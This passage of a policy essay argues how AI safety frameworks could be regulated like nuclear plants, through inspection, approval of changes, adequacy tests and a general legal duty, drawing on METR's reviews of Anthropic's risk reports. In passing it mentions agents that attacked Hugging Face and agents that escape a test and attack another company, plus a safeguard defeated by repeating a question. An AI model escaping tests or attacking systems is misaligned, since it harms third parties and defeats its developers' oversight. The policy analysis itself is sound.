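Both studies came out before Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest version. Their scores also depend heavily on the chosen criteria. SaferAI took its criteria from industries with decades of accident records, so a low score partly reflects how young the AI field is. Neither study measures how often a company keeps its promises, so a developer could score well with an ambitious framework that its staff ignore.

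### Inspectors with access

METR's work is the best available evidence that inspection would be useful, because its staff learned things from Anthropic's private figures that no reader of the public report could have known. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text as a result.

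But Anthropic sets the terms. It could have vetoed METR's October review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since announced closer access for METR's staff, with no right to veto what they publish, but it can still redact material. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

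The worry about helping rivals is a reasonable objection to publication, but it doesn't rule out inspection. ONR's inspectors read security plans that the public never sees. A government inspector could likewise read everything, publish conclusions and decide what to withhold. Unlike METR, the inspector could also order the company to fix a problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, argues that Congress should at least subpoena the full report. The main obstacle is probably hiring inspectors, since few people can assess this research and the companies pay them very well.

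### Control over changes

If a regulator had to approve each framework, a company couldn't remove a promise just before breaking it. The obvious objection is that approval would be too slow. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. ONR usually takes three months to handle a permission request, so five approvals in a row would have taken over a year. By then, some of the text would have described tests that nobody used any more. Anthropic said in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its own board to approve them in advance.

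ONR's decision to stop approving changes to EDF's minor operating rules suggests a narrower form of approval. An AI regulator could approve only the thresholds and the actions required when a model reaches them, leave the test methods to the company, and let changes that plainly make the rules stricter take effect at once. Anthropic would then have had to defend its July revision to a regulator with no stake in the outcome, and might well have succeeded. But companies and regulators would argue about which changes are stricter, and approval might make the regulator reluctant to criticise a threshold it had accepted.

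### A test of adequacy

Anthropic supports something close to a test of adequacy. It says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties, perhaps under national regulation, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation.

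The best argument for caution is in the same policy, where Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific detail on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. ONR can usually judge a licensee against relevant good practice, built up over decades on plant whose temperatures and pressures staff can measure. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.3 to 3, so no court could decide with much confidence whether the factor was above or below two.

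A test of adequacy could still be useful without settling close cases, because it could start with plainly poor arrangements, such as a deployment rule that a determined user can defeat by repeating the question. The low scores also understate how much good practice exists. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which adopted the best existing practice from each framework would score 52%, well above any of the twelve. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues proposed starting with broad principles and close supervision, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's findings on excessive paperwork in Britain are a warning of how this can go wrong.

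That burden would fall hardest on smaller companies. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stronger rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. SB 53's revenue limit already exempts most small developers, and Anthropic also wants a regulator to spare them unnecessary work.

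### A general duty, and the risk of weaker promises

Penalties give AI developers, like nuclear licensees, an incentive to promise little. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given fear of penalties as its reason for separating voluntary documents from legal ones, but a careful lawyer would probably recommend the separation. If penalties for breaking a framework rose and nothing else changed, companies would probably move more of the useful detail into documents they consider voluntary, or stop publishing it.

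A general duty would reduce that incentive, because a company could no longer protect itself by writing a weak framework. If the law required developers to protect the public from catastrophic harm so far as is reasonably practicable, xAI could be liable for a dangerous release even if the model had passed the 1-in-20 test. Detailed promises would become useful evidence that the company took the risk seriously, if its staff kept them. The duty would also apply to dangers that nobody thought to put in the framework.

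The ban on unreasonably risky models that New York dropped from the RAISE Act was roughly a general duty of this kind, and there are substantial objections to such a duty. A developer would have to guess what a court might later call unreasonable, when experts disagree enormously about the size of the danger. The reversed burden of proof in British safety law would also be hard to meet for a company whose engineers can't fully explain how their models work. Prosecutors would have trouble too, because they usually rely on an accident to prove the risk, and these frameworks are meant to prevent accidents that might kill thousands of people. A general duty would therefore work best for smaller failures, such as agents that escape from a test and attack another company, where inspectors can identify an incident and establish what the developer knew beforehand.
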